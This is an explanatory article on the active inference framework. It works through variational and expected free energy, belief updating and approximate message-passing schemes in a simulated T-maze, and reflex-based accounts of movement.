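# The two-stage loop of active inference: updating beliefs from past sensations and choosing actions under future uncertainty

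## The agent's model, its preferences and one turn of the loop

Active inference is a theory of perception, action and learning that Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, and his collaborators have developed since the 2000s. It describes an agent, such as a person, a rat or a computer program, with an internal model of how the world produces its sensations. The agent first revises its beliefs so that the model accounts for what it has already sensed, then acts so that its next sensations will fit the model. The model gives high probability to the sensations the agent prefers, such as warmth or food, so the agent also pursues its goals by acting to fit the model. Each action brings a new sensation, and the agent repeats both steps.

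The theory assigns a quantity to each half of this loop, and the agent tries to make both small. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) uses variational free energy (F) to measure the fit between the model and past observations, and expected free energy (G) to score possible courses of action against the agent's preferences. Both quantities are functions of probabilities, not physical energies, though their names come from statistical physics. Researchers have used them to simulate reading, eye movements, addiction, hallucinations and the neglect of one side of space that can follow brain damage.

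### Beliefs, entropy and surprise

A hidden state, written s, is a feature of the world that the agent cannot observe directly. An observation, written o, is a sample that reaches the agent's senses. When someone sits near a stove with closed eyes, the warmth they feel is an observation, and the stove's temperature is a hidden state they have to infer.

A belief, written q, is a probability distribution over something the agent does not know. In *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, De Vries (2026) gives the example of a teacher who writes a whole number between 1 and 100 on the back of a blackboard. A student gives each number a probability of 1/100, while the teacher, who wrote 57, gives 57 a probability of one. When the teacher turns the board, the student's belief changes but the number stays the same. An agent does not have to put such a belief into words. Da Costa and colleagues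 distinguish it from the beliefs of everyday psychology, which are attitudes to propositions.

Entropy measures how uncertain a distribution is. Its formula is H = −Σ p ln p, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. *The anatomy of choice* (Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a coin toss, which has far more entropy than tomorrow's sunrise. A fair coin toss has an entropy of ln 2, about 0.69 nats. The student at the blackboard starts with ln 100, about 4.6 nats, and the teacher has zero.

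The surprise of a single observation o is −ln p(o), where p(o) is the probability of o under the agent's model. If a resident of Helsinki gives snow a probability of 0.5, the surprise of seeing it is 0.69 nats, while for a resident of Rome who gives it 0.01, the surprise is 4.6 nats. Surprise in this sense can be high without anyone feeling startled. If the model's probabilities are right, the average surprise over many observations approaches the entropy of the observations. This is why the theory can switch between describing an agent as avoiding surprise at each moment and describing it as keeping to a narrow range of experiences over a lifetime.

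The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution Q lies from another distribution P: D[Q‖P] = Σ Q ln(Q/P). Suppose one forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.9 and a second gives it 0.5. The divergence of the first forecast from the second is about 0.37 nats. The divergence of the second from the first is about 0.51 nats, so unlike an ordinary distance, the measure depends on direction. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

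A plan, written π, is a fixed sequence of future actions, such as walking to the station and then taking the first train north. Most papers call it a "policy", which can confuse readers who know the word from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards. There, a policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. In *Active Inference* (Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2017), a plan instead gives an action for each moment in time. A fixed sequence cannot express a contingent plan, in which later actions depend on what the agent has observed or reached by then.

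### From Helmholtz to discrete decisions

The idea that perception is a kind of inference goes back to the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz, who wrote of "unconscious inference" in 1867. His first example was the setting sun, which appears to sink behind a stationary horizon even to people who know that the horizon is what moves. The visual system infers the causes of its input without deliberation, and knowing that the inference is wrong does not change what people see.

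Friston connected this view of perception to an account of how living things stay alive. In the argument he and his colleagues made in 2013, an organism that survives keeps itself within a small set of states. A human body, for example, stays near 37 °C. The organism's observations therefore have low entropy, which means their average surprise is low. It cannot calculate surprise directly, because that would require summing over every possible hidden cause of what it senses. But it can calculate variational free energy, which is never smaller than surprise, so keeping free energy low also keeps surprise low. The organism can lower free energy by changing its beliefs, which is perception, or by changing what it senses, which is action.

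*Five Fristonian Formulae* (Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues, 2025) traces the mathematics to Friston's earlier work on brain imaging. He used generative models, which are probabilistic descriptions of how unseen causes produce data, to infer the brain activity behind a scan. He later hypothesized that the brain itself might be fitting such a model to the data from its senses.

Early versions of active inference worked in continuous time, with quantities such as velocity and brightness. *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel, 2009) used one to question whether an agent needs reinforcement learning to acquire adaptive behaviour. To handle choices between distinct options, *Active inference and agency* (2012) recast the theory for partially observable Markov decision problems, a standard format in which time moves in steps, the agent sees the state of the world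 only through imperfect observations, and the next state depends only on the present state and the action. It replaced rewards and costs with prior beliefs about where the agent will end up. In 2013, Friston and colleagues scored plans by the KL divergence between the states an agent can reach and the states it believes it should occupy. They gave up some biological realism to model choice explicitly. Expected free energy, which credits information separately, took shape by 2015, and papers of 2016 and 2017 added learning and a proposal about neurons. Today's discrete models descend from this work.

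### A principle and a hypothesis about brains

"Active inference" can refer to two claims of very different standing. The first rests on the free energy principle, a mathematical statement about systems that persist. Da Costa and colleagues give two conditions for it. The system must keep returning to a characteristic range of states after disturbances, and a boundary, called a Markov blanket, must separate it from its surroundings so that inside and outside influence each other only through the boundary. Their example for the human body is the skin. When both conditions hold, an observer can describe the inside of the system as if it were inferring the state of the outside. De Vries stresses the "as if". The equations already determine how the system moves, and they allow but do not require an observer to read its internal states as beliefs.

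The second claim is a process theory, a hypothesis about the computations brains use to carry out such inference. The 2017 version by Friston and colleagues makes the falsifiable claim that the firing rate of a group of neurons represents the probability of a hidden state, and that the voltage across the cell membrane represents the logarithm of that probability. The paper also assigns steps of the computation to brain areas, with the caution that the assignment "should not be taken too seriously".

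Evidence for or against the process theory is not necessarily evidence for or against the principle. If neurons turned out to compute nothing like F, the process theory would be wrong, but the principle would be unaffected because it is not about neurons. Nor would a proof of the principle show that a rat compares plans before it turns left. Even the mathematical link from persistence to planning has weakened slightly under scrutiny. Da Costa and colleagues stated in their preprint that the most likely actions of persisting systems minimise expected free energy, but the published version says expected free energy "or a variant thereof". A simulation of the loop has to be judged separately, as a model of behaviour, by how well it predicts choices.

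### Food in one arm of a maze

The standard demonstration of the discrete theory uses a small T-shaped maze. In *Active inference and learning*, Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues (2016) placed a simulated rat at the centre of the maze, with a reward in either the left or the right arm. A cue in the lower arm indicated which. The rat had two moves and could not leave the left or right arm after entering it, so a rat without prior knowledge of the reward's location did best to visit the cue first. The baited arm delivered the reward 98% of the time.

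In a slightly richer version, the agent has something to infer before it moves. Food lies on the left or the right with equal prior probability. A smell at the entrance points to the correct side with probability 0.7. The correct arm yields food on 90% of visits and the other arm on 10%. A cue location reveals the correct side with certainty. The agent cannot leave an arm once entered.

The agent's generative model of this maze is a joint probability distribution over hidden states, observations and plans:

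P(o, s, π) = P(π) · P(s₁) · ∏ P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, π) · ∏ P(oₜ | sₜ)

Each hidden state here combines a location (entrance, cue location, left arm or right arm) with the side the food is on, so there are eight states. By convention, capital letters name the parts of the model.

A holds the last factor, the probability of each observation in each hidden state.

| Location | Observation | Food on the left | Food on the right |
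|---|---|---|---|
| Entrance | Smell points left | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Entrance | Smell points right | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Left arm | Food | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Left arm | Empty | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Right arm | Food | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Right arm | Empty | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Cue location | Cue reads left | 1 | 0 |
| Cue location | Cue reads right | 0 | 1 |

B holds the probability of each next state given the present state and the action, with one matrix per action. In the maze, an action is a choice of destination, and it always succeeds unless the agent is already in an arm, where every action leaves it in place. No action moves the food. D is the agent's belief about the starting state. The agent is certain that it starts at the entrance and considers the food equally likely to be on either side.

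C holds the agent's preferences as log probabilities, so preference has the same unit as information. Food has an entry of +c, an empty arm −c, and either cue reading 0. The smell needs no entry because the agent has already sensed it by the time it compares plans. Exponentiating the entries and rescaling the results to sum to one gives the probabilities. A weak preference of c = 0.5 makes food e¹, or about 2.7, times as probable as an empty arm. A strong preference of c = 2 makes it e⁴, or about 55, times as probable, with food at about 0.78, an empty arm at about 0.01 and each cue reading at about 0.10. Adding the same constant to every entry leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between entries matter.

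C enters the model through P(π) rather than through the factors for states and observations. The prior probability of a plan depends on its expected free energy, which depends on C. Researchers disagree about whether an agent's preferences should count as beliefs, and the source of those preferences is also unsettled. Under the free energy principle, they are the distribution of states to which the agent keeps returning, but in a simulation the researcher specifies them. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, observe that researchers have given hardly any attention to how preferences should be chosen. Many applications treat the reward signal of an existing task as the observation the agent prefers.

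The notation differs between papers. In the 2016 paper by Friston and colleagues, C stands for habitual transitions between states and U for preferences, and the 2017 paper also uses U for preferences. Later work has settled on C for preferences. *Simulating Emotions* follows this convention, and its model also includes E, which gives habitual plans a higher prior probability regardless of their expected results.

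### The model and the world that produces the sensations

The generative model is the agent's description of the maze. The literature calls the real mechanism that turns states and actions into sensations the generative process, and the two can differ. For example, a draught might carry the smell to the wrong side half the time while the agent's A matrix still holds 0.7. The agent would then update its beliefs correctly according to its model but be wrong more often than it expected.

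They can differ in structure as well as in numbers. Da Costa and colleagues allow that an agent's hidden states may correspond to nothing in the external world. A plan, for example, exists only in the model, unlike an action, which is an event in the world. *The graphical brain* describes plans as "fictive constructs" that become real through action. The agent infers which plan it is following, as it infers other unknowns, and then takes the action that plan implies. Treating control as inference in this way is the theory's central technical move.

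An agent can also start with a poor model and improve it. Torresan and colleagues study agents that must learn from experience how their actions change their position in a simple grid world. In the maze, the agent's A, B and D already match the true odds, and the only thing it doesn't know is which side the food is on.

### One turn

The agent arrives at the entrance and observes that the smell points left. It infers the hidden state by minimising F, which raises its belief that the food is on the left from a prior of 0.5 to 0.7.

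Next the agent scores its plans. Parr and colleagues explain that it cannot use F for this, because F is a function of observations and the agent has not yet made the relevant ones. It has to predict them from its model and average over the predictions to get a score, G. For the plan of going straight to the left arm, the model predicts food with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. For a first move to the cue location, it predicts no food on that move, only a reading that will show which side is correct. Any score that compares the two plans has to assign a value to information, and how G does so is the most disputed part of the theory.

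The agent then converts the scores into probabilities, giving plans with lower G higher probability, and uses these probabilities to choose an action. Versions of the theory differ in how the agent chooses. In the 2017 paper by Friston and colleagues, the agent averages its predictions over all plans and picks the action most likely to bring about the predicted next outcome, much as a reflex would. In the version used by Torresan and colleagues, the agent adds up the probabilities of all plans that share the same next action and takes the action with the largest total.

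If the agent goes to the cue and the cue indicates right, this observation lowers its belief in the left side from 0.7 to zero. The agent then scores its remaining options again and enters the right arm, where it expects food with probability 0.9. Learning happens more slowly. In simulations by Friston's group, the agent updates its beliefs about states after each observation but adjusts its model only at the end of a trial.

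F contributes to the choice of action as well as to perception. When a plan is already under way, the agent can calculate an F for each plan, which measures how well that plan explains the observations so far. The probability of a plan then depends on both F and G, and in models with habits on E too. The founding papers of 2016 and 2017 state that perception, action and learning all minimise variational free energy, and do not present F and G as separate aims. Da Costa and colleagues instead describe two complementary objectives.

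## Updating beliefs about hidden states from past and present observations

An agent at the entrance of the maze smells food on the left and has to decide how far to trust the smell. Bayes' rule gives the right answer. It turns a prior, p(s), the probability of each hidden state before the observation, into a posterior, p(s|o), the probability afterwards:

p(s|o) = p(o|s) · p(s) / p(o)

The A matrix gives the likelihood p(o|s) as 0.7 for the left and 0.3 for the right. Multiplying each by the prior of 0.5 gives 0.35 and 0.15. Their sum, 0.5, is p(o), and dividing each product by it gives a posterior of 0.7 for the left and 0.3 for the right.

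### Where Bayes' rule becomes too expensive

The denominator p(o), known as the evidence, is a sum over every hidden state that could have produced the observation. In the maze this sum has two terms, but in a realistic model it can have an enormous number. *An active inference theory of wine tasting and expertise* gives the example of a taster who notices a citrusy aroma. To calculate the probability of that aroma, the taster would have to go through every combination of grape variety, region, winemaking technique and chemical composition. Thirty features with two possible values each make more than a billion combinations.

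Time adds less to the problem than the number of possible state sequences suggests. The eight states of the maze can form about a billion billion sequences over 20 steps, but each state depends only on the one before it, so an agent can build up the sum one step at a time, with 64 multiplications per step. This shortcut doesn't help when there are many features. The agent that Da Costa and colleagues describe is also uncertain about its plan and its A matrix, so its evidence includes a sum over plans and an integral over all possible values of A. Champion, Grześ and Bowman (2021), in *Realizing active inference in variational message passing*, conclude that the calculation is intractable for all but the simplest models.

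### From the KL divergence to free energy

Variational inference replaces the sum with a search, in which the agent adjusts a belief q(s) until it is as close as possible to the posterior. Champion and colleagues compare this to estimating the area of a coffee stain by fitting an ellipse to it. The ellipse is easy to measure, but it will not match the stain exactly.

The KL divergence from the belief to the posterior measures how good the fit is. The agent cannot calculate this divergence directly, because it contains the unknown posterior. Replacing p(s|o) with p(o,s)/p(o) separates the part the agent can calculate from the part it can't:

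D[q(s)‖p(s|o)] = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(s|o)]

= E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o,s)] + ln p(o)

E_q stands for an average weighted by the belief q. The first term of the second line is the variational free energy:

F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o,s)]

It contains only the agent's belief and its generative model. Moving ln p(o) to the other side gives

F = −ln p(o) + D[q(s)‖p(s|o)]

The first term on the right is surprise. The second is never negative, so F is never smaller than surprise. Surprise does not depend on q, so the belief with the lowest F is also the belief closest to the posterior. Changing a belief can therefore close the gap between F and surprise, but it cannot reduce the surprise of an observation the agent has already made.

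Van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2025) show in *A concise mathematical description of active inference in discrete time* that if the agent can choose from all possible distributions, the distribution that minimises F is the exact posterior. The gap between F and surprise is then zero, and minimising F is another way to apply Bayes' rule. Langer, van Oostrum and Ay (2024) rely on this relationship in *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework*, where they simulate small round agents that learn to steer away from walls. Each agent's free energy is just the surprise of its latest observation given the earlier ones.

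In large models, using F reduces computation only when q has a simple form that breaks the average over q into small sums. Otherwise, that average is a sum over hidden states with as many terms as the sum in Bayes' rule. The form chosen for q also determines what errors the agent will make.

### Complexity and accuracy in the maze

The joint probability p(o,s) is the likelihood times the prior. Splitting it this way divides F into two parts:

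F = D[q(s)‖p(s)] − E_q[ln p(o|s)]

The first part, complexity, measures how far the belief has moved from the prior. The second, accuracy, is the average log probability of the observation under the belief. The table gives both for four beliefs the agent might hold after smelling food on the left. The surprise of this observation is −ln 0.5, or 0.693 nats.

| Belief (left/right) | Complexity | Accuracy | F | F minus surprise |
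|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5/0.5 | 0 | −0.780 | 0.780 | 0.087 |
| 0.7/0.3 | 0.082 | −0.611 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9/0.1 | 0.368 | −0.441 | 0.809 | 0.116 |
| 1/0 | 0.693 | −0.357 | 1.050 | 0.357 |

The agent starts in the first row, with its prior as its belief. For the second row, complexity is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.082, and accuracy is 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3 = −0.611. Moving to 0.7/0.3 adds 0.082 nats of complexity but raises accuracy by 0.169 nats, so F falls from 0.780 to 0.693, which equals the surprise. A more confident belief would raise accuracy further, but it would raise complexity by more. Full certainty has the highest accuracy in the table and the worst F, because the smell is too unreliable to justify it.

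Da Costa and colleagues compare this trade-off to Occam's principle, the preference for simple explanations. A good belief accounts for the observation while assuming little beyond what the agent already believed. The weight given to simplicity follows from Bayes' rule, so no one has to choose it.

### Messages from the past, the present and the future

In a task with several steps, the agent has a belief about the hidden state at every step, including steps that are over and steps still to come. The belief about the state at step τ combines three sources of information:

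ln q(sτ) = ln P(oτ|sτ) + forward message + backward message + constant

The first term is the evidence from the observation at that step. The forward message applies the B matrix to the agent's belief about the previous state to predict the current one. The backward message gives more weight to states that could have led to what the agent believes about the next step. The first step has no previous state, so D, the belief about the starting state, replaces the forward message. Applying a softmax to the total, which exponentiates it and rescales the results to sum to one, gives the new belief.

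Suppose the agent smells food on the left, enters the left arm and finds it empty. An empty left arm has a probability of 0.1 if the food is on the left and 0.9 if it is on the right. The food does not move, so this evidence applies to the first step as well as the second:

- left: 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.035
- right: 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.135

After rescaling, the belief that the food was on the left when the agent stood at the entrance is 0.21, down from 0.7. If the agent had found food in the arm, the belief would have risen to 0.95. Friston and colleagues call this revision of earlier states "postdiction". It helps learning because an agent that adjusts its model at the end of a trial can use what it later inferred about states that were unclear at the time.

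The agent infers future states in the same pass with the same equation, but without the observation term, because there is no observation yet. Before the agent moves, its belief about the food's side at step two therefore comes from the forward message alone, which gives 0.7/0.3. The agent later uses these beliefs about the future as predictions to score its plans, so it needs no separate mechanism for prediction.

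Friston and colleagues label each state by its distance from the start of the trial instead of its distance from the present. The same variable therefore represents the belief about the state at step two when it is a prediction at step one, a perception at step two and a memory at step three. *Time-consciousness in computational phenomenology* distinguishes these cases with two time labels, one for the moment a belief is about and one for the moment the agent holds it. Friston and colleagues update the beliefs about all steps together, which they consider more plausible for neurons than sweeping forward through the sequence and then back, as standard algorithms for the same problem do.

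### A separate set of beliefs for each plan

Future states depend on what the agent does, and so do the B matrices that produce the forward and backward messages. The agent therefore keeps a separate set of beliefs for each plan. It is certain that at step two it will be in the left arm if it plans to go straight there, or at the cue location if its plan starts with the cue. Under both plans, it gives a probability of 0.7 to the food being on the left, because no action moves the food.

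Da Costa and colleagues show that the agent can update its beliefs under each plan independently. The total free energy contains an average of the individual plans' free energies, and beliefs about states under one plan affect only that plan's F. But the number of beliefs grows quickly. With four possible destinations for each of two moves, the maze has 16 plans, so over three moments the agent needs 48 distributions, each covering eight states.

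Van Oostrum and colleagues avoid some of this work by treating the actions the agent has already taken as known. The agent's beliefs about the past are then the same under every remaining plan, and only its predictions differ.

### A gradual update that neurons might perform

The agent can also approach the minimum of F gradually, by following its slope. In this form, a variable v changes at a rate given by an error, and softmax turns v into a belief:

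dv/dt = ε

ε = likelihood + forward message + backward message − ln q(s)

q(s) = softmax(v)

The likelihood enters as a logarithm, as before. The error ε is the difference between the log belief that the three sources support and the agent's current log belief. Apart from a constant that softmax cancels, ε is also the downward slope of F, so the belief stops changing when F reaches a minimum. In the maze, if each step closes half of the remaining gap in log odds, the belief in the left side rises from 0.5 to 0.60, 0.65 and 0.68 as it moves toward 0.7.

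In the process theory, v is a membrane voltage and q is a firing rate, and Friston and colleagues equate the error ε with the current that raises or lowers the voltage. The connections between groups would carry the model's log probabilities. Da Costa and colleagues interpret softmax as inhibition between neighbouring groups, since raising one probability lowers the others. The whole process would have to settle before the next observation arrives, and the eyes sample a scene about four times a second. Da Costa and colleagues warn that ε differs from the prediction error of predictive coding, which is used in continuous-time models.

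The current version of the theory uses the same kind of update. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) recalculates each belief from the latest versions of the others until the beliefs stop changing. This gives the same solutions as following the slope.

The resemblance to neurons is only weak evidence for this particular scheme. *Neuronal message passing using Mean-field, Bethe, and Marginal approximations* (Parr, Markovic and colleagues, 2019) expresses three different inference schemes as equations of this type. In all three, inputs change a voltage and softmax turns the voltage into a firing rate, so neurons that behave this way could be running any of them.

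### What the approximations leave out

The three schemes differ in the form they allow the belief q to take. The mean-field approximation treats the states at different steps as independent, so the joint belief is the product q(s₁) · q(s₂) · … · q(s_T). This product omits every link between steps, such as food on the left now making food there later more likely. The links still influence the result through the messages, but each message uses only an average over the neighbouring belief.

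The Bethe approximation also keeps a joint belief for each pair of neighbouring states. It ignores only dependencies among three or more variables that the pairs don't capture. A simple chain of states has none, so the approximation is exact there. Its messages are those of belief propagation, a standard algorithm for probabilistic models. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) describes belief propagation and variational message passing, the mean-field scheme, as ways of minimising the same quantity, the Bethe free energy. Belief propagation requires only that local beliefs agree where they overlap, while variational message passing also requires them to split into independent parts.

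A small change to the maze shows the drawback of assuming independence. Suppose the food switches sides between steps with probability 0.1, and the agent has smelled food on the left but has not yet moved. The exact belief that the food is on the left is 0.70 for step one and 0.70 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.66 for step two.

| Scheme | Food on the left at step one | Food on the left at step two |
|---|---|---|
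| Exact posterior and Bethe | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Mean-field | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Marginal | 0.73 | 0.60 |

One reason the mean-field belief is overconfident is that its forward message averages the logarithms of the transition probabilities, while belief propagation takes the logarithm of their average. Averaging logarithms penalises unlikely transitions more heavily. If the belief at step one is 0.70, the mean-field message gives 0.71 for step two, so the agent becomes slightly surer of the food's position even though the food has had a chance to move.

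Second, the agent counts the same evidence repeatedly. Its belief about step two comes entirely from step one, but the agent uses the backward message from step two as further support for step one. This raises the belief about step one to 0.85, which raises the belief about step two, and both keep rising until they settle at 0.92 and 0.86. The only evidence is a single smell that is right 70% of the time. In belief propagation, the backward message leaves out whatever came from its recipient, so a future step without observations adds nothing to the belief about step one.

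Parr and colleagues designed the marginal approximation as a compromise. It builds messages from the current beliefs about neighbouring states, as the mean-field scheme does, but takes the logarithm of an average, as belief propagation does. It then halves the forward and backward messages to correct for the double counting. In the example, this brings the first belief close to the exact value but makes the second too uncertain.

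In their own simulation, two hidden features changed at random over 15 steps, and the observations depended on only one of them. The agent knew the starting state of both. With belief propagation, it became less and less sure of the unobserved feature, as it should have. With the mean-field scheme, it was already nearly certain about almost every step after the first observation, and it remained confident about the unobserved feature even near the end. It also misjudged four states that the other two schemes got right. In those cases the observation fitted the true state well, but the mean-field belief followed the most probable transition.

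Parr and colleagues then added up the KL divergences from the exact beliefs. The total was 86.06 nats for the mean-field scheme and 3.79 nats for the marginal one. This gap comes from one simulated sequence, so its size may not be typical, but the two-step example shows that the direction of the error follows from the equations.

They also observe that the schemes would largely agree if the transitions were certain, because all of them would then be confident. This is true when the agent knows the starting state, as it did in their simulation, but not in the original maze, where the food never moves but the agent doesn't know which side it is on. If the agent's beliefs about the two steps are independent and leave both sides open, it gives some probability to the food being on the left at step one and on the right at step two. That sequence has zero probability under the model, so F is infinite.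 Only complete certainty about the side keeps F finite, so a strict mean-field agent would become certain that the food is on the left after a single smell. Its F would be 1.050, compared with 0.693 for the exact belief.

The marginal scheme has weaker mathematical support than the other two because it rests on an inequality that Parr and colleagues conjectured but did not prove. They also suggested that the factor of one half could itself be fitted to data. Even so, Da Costa and colleagues reported in 2020 that the latest software for active inference used the scheme. The Bethe approximation also has a weakness when the links between variables form loops, because belief propagation may then never settle, or may settle on poor beliefs.

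Active inference researchers have used different approximations. According to *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution*, some papers treated states and actions as fully independent, others let states depend on actions but not on each other, and later ones used the Bethe form. This choice can affect planning as well as the accuracy of perception. Champion and colleagues found that a fully factorised belief changed how the agent scored its plans, so that it sought certainty and ignored whether outcomes were the ones it preferred.

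### Which scheme might a brain use?

Parr and colleagues estimate that a network for mean-field or marginal updates needs half as many groups of neurons as a network for belief propagation. For the eight states of the maze over three moments, that is 48 groups instead of 96. *The Discrete and Continuous Brain* explains the difference. In the mean-field scheme, neurons that represent a belief can send it through different connections to produce several messages. In belief propagation, each message depends on other messages, so the network must carry separate forward and backward streams.

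Needing fewer cells does not settle the matter. Parr and colleagues acknowledge that different branches of a single neuron might hold different messages, which would remove the need for extra cells. *A detailed theory of thalamic and cortical microcircuits for predictive visual inference* includes the extra cells and generally gives each outgoing message its own neuron. When Parr and colleagues compared their networks with known cortical circuitry, the data could not reliably distinguish between them.

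In one proposed test, people would first learn the statistics of a sequence and then watch new examples while researchers recorded their brain activity. If the brain uses the mean-field scheme, most of the belief change should happen early, so the first few items should produce the strongest responses. People should also misremember the transitions as more predictable than they were. Belief propagation and the marginal scheme would be much harder to tell apart.

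Which scheme the brain uses matters for some theories of mental illness. One account of schizophrenia proposes that sensory messages reverberate in the brain because inhibitory cells fail to subtract them, so the person counts the same evidence twice. Parr and colleagues point out that this explanation requires the brain to use belief propagation, since the other two schemes don't subtract messages in this way. Explanations based on unusual prior beliefs work equally well with any of the three.

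### Small models can use exact inference

For the maze, none of these approximations is necessary. Van Oostrum and colleagues describe the simplest form of the update, which applies Bayes' rule directly at each step:

q(sₜ) ∝ P(oₜ|sₜ) · Σ P(sₜ|sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) · q(sₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over the previous states, and aₜ₋₁ is the action the agent has just taken. The agent predicts its present state from its last belief, multiplies this prediction by the likelihood of the new observation, and rescales the result. For future states, it leaves out the likelihood. Van Oostrum and colleagues regard the usual message-passing methods as efficient approximations to this calculation.

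Exact updating is practical when the agent can list all its hidden states and the transition matrices are small enough to multiply. For example, *Revealing human sensitivity to a latent temporal structure of changes* fits an active inference model to people's choices and uses Bayes' rule to calculate exact beliefs about the discrete states. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* notes that researchers can replace its variational messages with belief propagation messages to get exact beliefs about individual states.

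When a model has many features, van Oostrum and colleagues reduce the computation by assuming that each feature changes independently of the others. But a single observation can depend on several features, so its likelihood given one feature depends on what the agent believes about the rest. They therefore update the beliefs about each feature in turn until the beliefs stop changing, which makes the result approximate again.

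## Acting so that present sensations match predictions

An agent can also lower F by keeping its belief and moving until its observations match it. The earlier, continuous-time form of active inference explains all action this way. In this form, the agent doesn't compare plans or use a separate score for the future. Perception and movement run at the same time, and both reduce F.

### One quantity, two equations

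Hidden states in this form are quantities that vary smoothly, such as the angle of a joint. The models usually assume Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise, so the agent mainly has to keep track of the mean of its belief, μ. How much a signal counts depends on its precision, which is the inverse of its variance. Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *The free energy principle for action and perception*, show that F then becomes a sum of squared prediction errors, each weighted by a precision. For a single position it is, apart from a constant,

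F = ½ λₒ (o − μ)² + ½ λₚ (μ − η)²

Here o is the position the senses report, η is the position the agent's prior predicts, and λₒ and λₚ are the precisions of the two. Belief and action each follow the downward slope of F:

dμ/dt = −∂F/∂μ = λₒ (o − μ) − λₚ (μ − η)

da/dt = −∂F/∂a = −(∂o/∂a) · λₒ (o − μ)

The belief equation moves μ toward both the sensed and the predicted position. In the action equation, a is the action and ∂o/∂a is the rate at which the sensation changes with the action. Action does not appear in F, so it can lower F only by changing o. Full models also track velocity and acceleration, and their belief equation has an extra term that moves the belief along with the motion it predicts.

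Suppose a hand is at 0 cm, the prior predicts 10 cm, both precisions are 1, and one unit of action moves the hand 1 cm.

| Stage | Sensed position (cm) | Belief (cm) | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Belief has settled, hand still | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| Hand on its way | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Hand has arrived | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Perception alone can halve the free energy, F, by moving the belief to a value between the evidence and the prior. The remaining 5 cm of sensory error then drives the hand forward until the error is gone.

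In this scheme, a goal is a prediction that is false when the agent adopts it. Buckley and colleagues simulated an agent on a line with a heat source, where temperature depended only on position, but the agent's model predicted that the temperature would drift to 4 by itself. The agent started at a temperature of 20 and could not move at first, so its belief settled between the sensed temperature and the desired one. Once it could move, it travelled until it sensed 4. The researchers had to supply ∂o/∂a by building the slope of the temperature into the agent.

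### How a reflex fulfils a prediction

An animal also needs something that relates its actions to its sensations. Adams, Shipp and Friston (2012), in *Predictions not commands*, propose that reflexes in the spinal cord do this for proprioception, the sense of the body's own position and movement. When someone bends an elbow, the steps would be as follows:

1. The motor cortex sends the spinal cord a prediction of the signals that stretch receptors in the biceps would give if the elbow were already bending.
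2. The receptors signal that the muscle is longer than predicted. The two signals oppose each other in the spinal cord, and the difference is a proprioceptive prediction error.
3. The error excites motor neurons, and the biceps contracts.
4. As the muscle shortens, the receptors' signals approach the prediction and the error fades.

The knee-jerk reflex works the same way. A tap on the tendon stretches the thigh muscle, the receptors signal more stretch than predicted, and the leg kicks. In the reflex, the mismatch comes from a change in sensation, whereas in a voluntary movement it comes from a change in prediction.

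A similar mid-twentieth-century idea, Merton's servo hypothesis, had failed. It held that the brain sets a desired muscle length by adjusting the stretch receptors, and that the stretch reflex then brings the muscle to that length. Later experiments showed that the neurons that adjust the receptors and the neurons that contract the muscle become active together, not in sequence, and that the reflex is too weak to hold a muscle at a set length under heavy loads. In the version of Adams and colleagues, descending signals reach both kinds of neuron at once and specify the whole course of the movement, including its velocity, not only its endpoint.

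### The objection from optimal control

Optimal control theory, which Adams and colleagues call a dominant model of movement, holds that the motor cortex sends commands chosen to minimise a cost. On this view, a prediction cannot serve as a command. A forward model predicts the sensations that a given command will cause, but to move, the brain needs an inverse model, which turns a desired result into muscle activity. This is hard because the muscle activity that brings a hand to a given place depends on where the arm starts. Buckley and colleagues concede that the idea of an innate inverse model at first seems "somewhat troublesome".

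Active inference still needs an inverse step, but a much simpler one than optimal control does. In optimal control, the inverse model has to convert a goal in external space into body coordinates and then into motor commands. In active inference, the generative model already predicts the signals from each muscle's receptors, so the reflex only has to contract a muscle that is longer than predicted.

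Adams and colleagues argue that the motor cortex sends predictions rather than commands. In monkeys, stimulating a single point activated either the biceps or the triceps, depending on how far the arm was bent, whereas a command should activate the same muscle every time. Stimulating a point for half a second brought the arm to a particular place from any starting position, though this longer stimulation is controversial because it overrides the cortex's normal activity. The team also compared the motor system's descending connections with those of the visual system, which they take to carry predictions. The two matched in most respects, but they begin in different layers of cortex.

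The brain still has to work out which muscle sensations go with a goal such as a sound. Bradshaw, Press and Davis (2026), in *Active inference and speech motor control*, give the example of saying "head". The speaker wants to hear a certain vowel and must infer how the tongue and jaw would feel while producing it. They call learning this mapping an important challenge for the theory. The reply therefore solves the step from muscle sensations to muscle activity, but leaves the generative model to handle the step from sounds or places to muscle sensations.

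Speech is also a hard case because auditory feedback arrives late. DIVA, a standard model, handles the delay by adding preplanned commands that run without feedback. Another model, state feedback control, uses a copy of each command (an efference copy) to estimate where the tongue and lips are before the feedback arrives. Active inference needs no such copy because the descending signal is already a sensory prediction, but Bradshaw and colleagues class it as relying on feedback control alone.

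Behaviour may not settle the dispute. *Active Inference for an Intelligent Agent in Autonomous Reconnaissance Missions* (2025) points out that in linear systems with Gaussian noise, minimising F produces the same behaviour as a standard optimal controller. It also describes engineering uses, including a controller that sets the torques of a seven-joint robot arm from camera images and joint sensors, and adapts when a person interferes.

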